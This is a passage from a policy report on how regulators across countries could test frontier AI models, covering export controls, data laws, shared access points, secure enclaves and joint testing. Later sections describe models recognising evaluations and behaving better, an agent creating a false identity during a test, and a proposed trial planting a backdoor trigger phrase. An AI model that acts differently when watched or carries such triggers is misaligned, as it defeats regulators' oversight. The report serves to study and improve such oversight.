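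A clause on source code alone probably does not cover a model's weights, because programmers do not write them and the EU's access regulation lists them separately from source code. A developer could reply that the CPTPP does not define source code, and that anyone who holds the weights has the most valuable part of the software. Governments that want deep audits should settle the question by adding an exception for regulators to their next trade agreements.

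### When the home government forbids access

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. They can stop an audit even if the developer, auditor and foreign regulator all want it.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. For the next year, a developer might reasonably have thought that export controls concerned chips much more than models.

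On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported the first easing of the restrictions on 27 June, and both models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. An executive order from the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

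Rasser describes both models as offline worldwide, so foreign authorities that used them in the ordinary way must have lost access. It is less clear what happened to special testing arrangements. ENISA did not yet have access, since it received Mythos 5 only in September, though the withdrawal may have delayed its talks with Anthropic. It is not publicly known whether the British institute kept a separate connection.

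Certain American organisations regained access first, so a European regulator partway through an evaluation would have had to wait for its results.

Keeping the weights on the developer's machines would not fully solve the problem. American rules treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A French examiner in San Francisco might therefore need a licence to study a model's internals, but would be less likely to need one to see only test scores.

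The controls generally do not apply to weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, and the government can license a particular transfer. An existing exemption lets exporters send some controlled items to agencies of cooperating governments. A similar exemption for approved AI examiners would be a modest change that the United States could make without a treaty. It would also need to include a promise not to cut off an evaluation partway through, because without one it would not have helped anyone in June.

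### Sending evidence out of China

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in the country from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Another law applies the same rule to personal information. A company that breaks the 2021 law can face a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can close its business.

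Suppose the AI Office asks a Chinese developer for the training records of a model on sale in Europe. If the records are in China and the AI Office counts as a law enforcement agency, the developer would need Beijing's approval to hand them over. The AI Office seems likely to count as one because it can investigate companies and seek fines. Without approval, the developer would have to break either European or Chinese law.

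The rule mainly blocks a foreign regulator from obtaining a Chinese developer's internal records. It does not stop the regulator from testing the developer's chatbot through its public service or studying published weights.

European law has a similar provision in Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation. A foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, though the company may have other legal grounds for sending the data. This rule could apply if an American regulator demanded users' conversations from the French developer Mistral. Removing personal details would usually avoid the problem, because an auditor rarely needs to know who typed a question.

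China could approve requests one at a time or agree to a standing procedure. The obvious template is the deal that gave American inspectors access to Chinese audit papers through China's regulator.

### State secrets

Secrecy laws make it a crime to reveal information that a government has classified. They affect AI audits when a developer works for the armed forces or when the test uses classified information.

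The clearest case is a test of whether a model gives accurate help with building a nuclear weapon. The examiner has to know the right answers, but American law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Even a model's correct answer could be classified. The United States might therefore tell other governments that a model had failed but refuse to show them why.

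Before 2022, auditors of Chinese state companies were uncertain about what they were allowed to show foreigners. A Chinese AI developer with state customers could face the same uncertainty. In the EU, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

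A developer can sometimes separate the secret material. For example, it could give examiners the civilian version of a model and leave out military contracts and training data. That would not work when testing a model for nuclear weapons information, which requires examiners with security clearances and an agreement between their governments. The United States and the United Kingdom have exchanged nuclear weapons information under such an agreement since 1958, but few countries have a similar one.

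### Contract, legislation or treaty

The table shows the smallest change that would remove each barrier.

| Barrier | Contract with the developer | Legislation or a government decision | Treaty or other agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach abroad | Enough for a voluntary visit | Lets a regulator attach conditions to its own market | Needed for compulsory entry |
| Doubt about unreleased models in the EU | Enough for voluntary tests | Needed to settle the Act's scope, unless a court does it first | Not needed |
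| Trade secrets | Enough in most cases | Needed to compel disclosure | Needed for regular sharing of confidential files |
| Source-code clauses | Enough if access is voluntary | Cannot override the agreement | Needed to add an exception |
| Export controls | Not enough | A licence or exemption from the home government | Useful as protection against a sudden change |
| Chinese data law | Not enough | Approval from Beijing, case by case | Needed for a dependable route |
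| State secrecy | Enough only if the developer can remove the secret parts | Declassification or security clearances | Needed to share classified tests |

Contracts are the best place to start, because they need no new law and have already given British testers and ENISA access to American models. A standard contract could list the permitted tests, the regulators who may read the report, and how each must protect it. But a developer can decline to sign, and even a willing developer cannot promise that its government will allow the tests.

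The United States could make those contracts much more reliable by exempting approved examiners from export licensing. That would probably help allied regulators more than years spent negotiating a treaty right to enter laboratories, which few of them could use well yet. Contracts would achieve much less between the United States and China, because either government can forbid access and has reasons to.

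### A demand for weights in California

None of these cases has yet included a public dispute over a model's internals. The formal investigations the Commission is preparing could lead to one.

Suppose the European Commission orders a developer to give Commission experts access to the weights of an escaped research model, which exists only on servers in California. The developer replies that the AI Act does not cover research and that American export controls forbid the access. The Commission fines the developer, which appeals to the EU's courts.

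The judges could decide whether the Act covers the model, but they could not order the Commerce Department to issue a licence. If they upheld the fine and the department then licensed the examination, other regulators would have good evidence that the regulator of a large market can obtain weights held abroad. If the developer paid the fine and still refused, or left the European market, the power to demand weights would be much weaker than it appears on paper. A ruling that the Act does not cover research models would leave the question to EU legislators, who could name internal use in the text, as California did.

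Such a case could take years. The British institute or the AI Office could get a partial answer much sooner by asking an American developer to apply for a licence on its behalf. The licence would cover a white-box test of one named model on the company's own machines. If the American government refused it, that would show that the government is the obstacle, even if the developer is willing.

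## Can one technical access point serve many regulators?

Even if a developer agrees to open its model to ten regulators and its government allows it, somebody has to build the connection. Ten separate connections would cost more than one shared connection, give thieves more ways in and probably produce results that nobody could compare.

A single access point could probably serve many regulators for black-box tests today, because most of the software exists and institutes in several countries already use it. White-box access from abroad is less certain, since nobody has publicly shown several regulators sharing it on a frontier model. Shared access would not by itself make results comparable. Government institutes have asked the same model the same questions and got scores several points apart, because they set up the test or graded the answers differently.

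### From login to signed result

Suppose South Korea's regulator wants to know whether Heron, the imaginary Singaporean model, can help someone break into a power station. A shared access point might handle the request in five steps:

1. It identifies the regulator. Governments keep a list of approved examiners, and each examiner logs in with a physical security key as well as a password.
2. It grants a level of access. A permit lists every operation the examiner may carry out, such as reading log-probabilities or fine-tuning a copy of Heron, and expires on a fixed date.
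3. It runs the test close to the weights. The regulator sends encrypted questions to a secured computer in the developer's data centre, and the weights stay there.
4. It records the model version, settings, questions, answers and grades. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who deletes or changes one breaks the chain.
5. It releases the results that the permit allows, with a digital signature that other regulators can check.

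A limit on how much data can leave through the access point would help protect the weights. If Heron has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, the file is about 1,000 gigabytes. Test results are mostly text, so one gigabyte a day might be plenty. At that rate, an intruder would need nearly three years to copy the whole model this way.

Inspect, from the UK institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, are free programs that already run tests and record the results. The missing pieces are mostly institutional, such as the list of examiners, the permits and an agreement on who operates the system. The regulators should keep the test log themselves, because the EU can order a developer to switch off its own log.

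### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

When a regulator tests a model on the developer's computer, the developer could read the questions or substitute a safer model, and the regulator could copy the weights.

A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps its data encrypted to everyone outside, including the computer's owner. Some recent AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, support enclaves, and in tests, using one slowed typical language model queries by less than about 7%.

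Remote attestation lets someone check remotely what software an enclave is running. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The Korean regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides approved. If the fingerprints match, the regulator sends the key that unlocks its questions. The developer makes the same check before unlocking the weights. The program then runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

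Attestation can also confirm which weights file the enclave loaded, but not that customers use the same one. To check that, the regulator could send the same questions to the public service and compare the answers, or require attestation from the computers that serve customers.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, piloted this approach with Anthropic and the UK institute. The pilot used public questions and GPT-2, a small model that has long been public. It worked, which suggests that the basic exchange is sound. But GPT-2 fits easily on one chip, whereas a frontier model needs many, and the pilot involved only one government institute.

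Enclaves are also weaker against someone who can open the computer. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected computer look like a secure one. The developer owns the building in this design, so enclaves should stop a curious employee but may not stop a developer or government determined to cheat. Rival states would probably also want seals and cameras around the computer, like those the IAEA uses at nuclear sites.

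### The risk at each level of access

After workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access could contribute to theft, tampering and other harms. The table lists the risks they rated high and some of the controls they suggest.

| What the examiner can reach | Risks rated high | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Ways around the safety controls | Time limits on attack tests; rules for reporting weaknesses |
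| Weights and internal states, read only | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; computers that block exports |
| Weights, with power to change them | Tampering; loss of safety controls; harmful use; access that outlasts its purpose | Isolated fine-tuning; logins that expire automatically |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Access only to what the test needs |
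| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure storage; security training |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins; access that outlasts its purpose | Physical security keys; regular checks of who has access |

The ratings are rough expert judgments about private evaluators and closed models. Hurel and colleagues left government regulators out of their study, but a regulator's login would be just as useful to a thief as a private evaluator's.

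The rating for test results matters most for a shared system. An attacker who obtained a database of every regulator's findings could learn how to defeat the safeguards of every major model. The access point should therefore store each model's results separately, each set with its own key, and let regulators see only the files they need. Examiners who want to change the weights should work on a temporary copy that the computer deletes afterwards.

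### Same model, different scores

The International Network has run three joint tests, mainly to find out how institutes should test models together.

| Date | Models | Material | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual knowledge test | 14 in the multilingual test |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to defeat safeguards | 10 |
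| Published July 2025 | Two models acting as agents on leaks and fraud; two on hacking | 156 leak and fraud tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks | 9 for leaks and fraud |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the 2024 test. On the mathematics questions, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%, so the model seemed to make almost three times as many mistakes in Singapore's test. The institutes compared code and transcripts and found that the scores differed because they had limited the length of answers and extracted the final number differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

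Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, though nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had spent longer on their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. The British score is closer to what the model does with basic instructions, and the American score is closer to what it can do with expert help. A regulator looking for dangerous abilities needs the American kind of test, because a capable criminal would also work on the instructions.

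Some test settings affect results much more than others. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the 2025 hacking tests, changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) barely helped. But temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made a large difference to one model. On one set of tasks, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15.

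Official accounts of the experiment differ on which model this was. The full report names Model E, while a summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F. A signed record of each run would make it possible to check quickly which model was used.

Faulty test environments also made models look less capable. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A regulator could easily mistake such failures for evidence that a model is safe.

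### Who grades the answers?

Institutes often use another AI model to judge a model's answers, because people cannot read millions of them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with human graders in ten languages. The judge and the graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese.

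Japan's institute published a detailed breakdown for 400 answers from one model. Human graders found 81 of them unacceptable, but the AI judge flagged only 41 of those. The same answers were therefore about 80% acceptable according to the human graders and 90% according to the AI judge. The judge flagged no answers that the human graders had accepted, so it could still help find some of the bad answers quickly. But the human graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made the two agree more often than they otherwise would.

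AI judges did worse at grading agents, whose actions are harder to follow. In the leak and fraud tests, one judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. Some judges passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, while human graders failed it for starting the task.

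Vij and colleagues report that Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and that French and English graders judged similar answers differently. Sometimes the law also differs, as with a prompt that involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada but not in Britain. A shared access point should therefore keep the model's answer separate from each country's grade.

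### What the Network has agreed

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, completed in July 2026, is the first guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends that evaluators first define what they are measuring, then judge every model's answers with the same criteria and graders. It also recommends that they check AI judges against people on a sample of answers, keep full logs and report the uncertainty of each score. They should record the model version, the company hosting the model, the temperature and whether safeguards were on.

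This covers most of what went wrong in the 2024 test. However, the guide does not fix a temperature or a number of questions, so two institutes could follow it and still get different scores. It lets evaluators adjust prompts to suit a model when they want to find out what the model can do.

The guide also excludes some of the tests that regulators most need for frontier models. It does not cover attacks on safeguards or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and it does not cover agents in depth. Korea's question about the power station could involve all three. The Network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

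The guide leaves out the interpretation of results as well, which is sensible for a group whose members have different laws.

### Is a seven-point gap real?

Suppose the Korean and British institutes each give Heron 200 hacking questions, and it scores 62% in Korea and 55% in Britain. Before they argue about methods, they should check whether the gap could be chance. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from luck alone, is:

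√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The seven-point gap is only 1.4 times as large. If Heron were equally good in both tests, a gap of seven points or more would still appear about 15% of the time. If both countries banned any model scoring above 60%, Korea could therefore ban Heron while Britain allowed it, purely by chance.

This formula applies when each institute chooses its questions independently. If both used the same 200, they can learn more by comparing results question by question. Suppose Heron succeeded on 24 questions only in Korea and on 10 only in Britain, with the same result in both countries on the rest. The standard error then falls to about 2.9 points, and the gap is 2.4 times as large. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the institutes should look for a difference in settings or grading. They can compare results this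 way only if the access point records every answer and not just the total.

Following the Network's guide could make small tests less precise. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust the test and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. This prevents evaluators from tuning a test to the questions they report, but it would leave only 40 to 60 of the 200 questions for the final score. If each score were based on 50 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be nearly 10 points.

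### Ten regulators, one run

Scale AI, an American data company, announced a plan with the US institute to let developers test a model once and share the results with institutes in other countries. The idea is attractive, but developers may prefer a different host because Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

The 2025 hacking tests give an idea of the savings. The basic run had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt:

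| Arrangement | Maximum tokens for one model |
|---|---|
| One shared run | About 3 billion |
| Ten regulators each run everything | About 30 billion |
| One shared run, plus a private run a tenth as large for each regulator | About 6 billion |

At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, ten separate runs would cost at most $150,000 and one shared run at most $15,000. The real costs would be lower because many attempts end early. Tokens are cheap compared with the staff who design tests and read the results. Regulators may not even have to pay for the tokens, since METR reports that AI companies have given it tokens for evaluations.

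Limited time is a better reason for regulators to share tests. If a developer opens a model for only a week before release, ten regulators may have to queue for the same secured computer. Small private tests would still be worth adding because they could catch problems the shared one misses.

### How much assurance could it support?

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four grades of audit, called "AI Assurance Levels". A shared API could supply the model tests for the lowest level, and access to log-probabilities would help with the second. The third would require the connection to stay open for years and cover every new version of the model.

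The access point alone could not deliver any of these grades, because every audit also needs company records, and examiners would see only the models the developer had connected. A signed test result should be labelled with the grade it supports.

### More users, more leaks

Critics can reasonably object that every extra user makes a leak more likely. If each regulator has a 2% chance of having a login stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, ten regulators have an 18% chance of at least one such theft (1 − 0.98^10). Hurel and colleagues found that stolen logins and access that stays open too long worsen other risks at every level.

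But ten regulators could have a small joint team run the white-box tests and share the signed results with all of them. Each regulator could keep a separate login for black-box tests, where a stolen login would give a thief less. This would work well among allies, but the United States and China would probably each refuse to rely on a team that had none of its own people.

### Tests that companies should not see

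Regulators may also want to keep their questions secret from developers. An enclave helps, but the developer will want to check that the test contains no code for stealing the weights. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer inspect the test program while the questions stay encrypted.

When one regulator keeps its test questions secret, other regulators have to trust a test they cannot read. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons. The access point could also let one country run another's secret questions without seeing them. Korea, for example, could run Britain's questions on a new model and confirm Britain's score, but it could not tell whether the questions were any good. To judge that, a few specialists from both countries would have to read the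 questions in a secure room.

### Models that notice the test

A third problem is that models increasingly recognise evaluations and may behave better during them. The UK AI Security Institute raised this problem again in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Seah and colleagues saw signs that agents recognised the leak and fraud tests as evaluations. One agent submitted an application under a false identity it had created, while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly".

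A common access point could make this worse if every test reached the model in the same recognisable format. Regulators could reduce the problem by making test traffic look like ordinary use and changing its format often. With white-box access, they could also look for internal signs that the model may have recognised a test. None of these methods is reliable yet. The Network's guide warns that a model may recognise a test without its output showing this, and that measuring such recognition is still an open research problem.

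This weakens reassuring results more than dangerous ones. A model that behaves well in a test may only have detected that it was being observed, but a model that breaks into a system clearly has the ability to do so. Regulators should therefore give dangerous results much more weight.

### A trial with planted faults

The most useful trial would have three regulators test several versions of the same model through one access point. The regulators could be the UK institute, the EU AI Office and South Korea's institute. An independent team would prepare the versions and plant faults in some of them. One version might obey dangerous requests that contain a rare phrase, and another might be an older model with a false label. At least two versions should be identical, so that the regulators can see how much their scores vary when the model is the same.

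Each regulator would run a common test of at least 400 questions and a secret test of its own. Meanwhile, security specialists would use one regulator's login to try to steal the model's weights and the other regulators' questions. A second group, with physical access to the computer, would try to forge an attestation. The first round should use a model whose weights are already public, so that a successful theft would do no harm.

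The access point would pass if every regulator spotted the false label, their scores on the identical versions differed no more than chance would explain, and the specialists failed to steal or forge anything. The regulators should also find the rare phrase more often with white-box access than without it, since otherwise the extra security risk would be hard to justify.

A second round would need a closed frontier model that runs across many chips, and a developer and home government willing to allow the test. If the only problem were disagreement between scores, regulators could fix it with stricter settings and better graders. If the specialists extracted the weights, regulators abroad should have only black-box access until engineers had fixed the security flaw.
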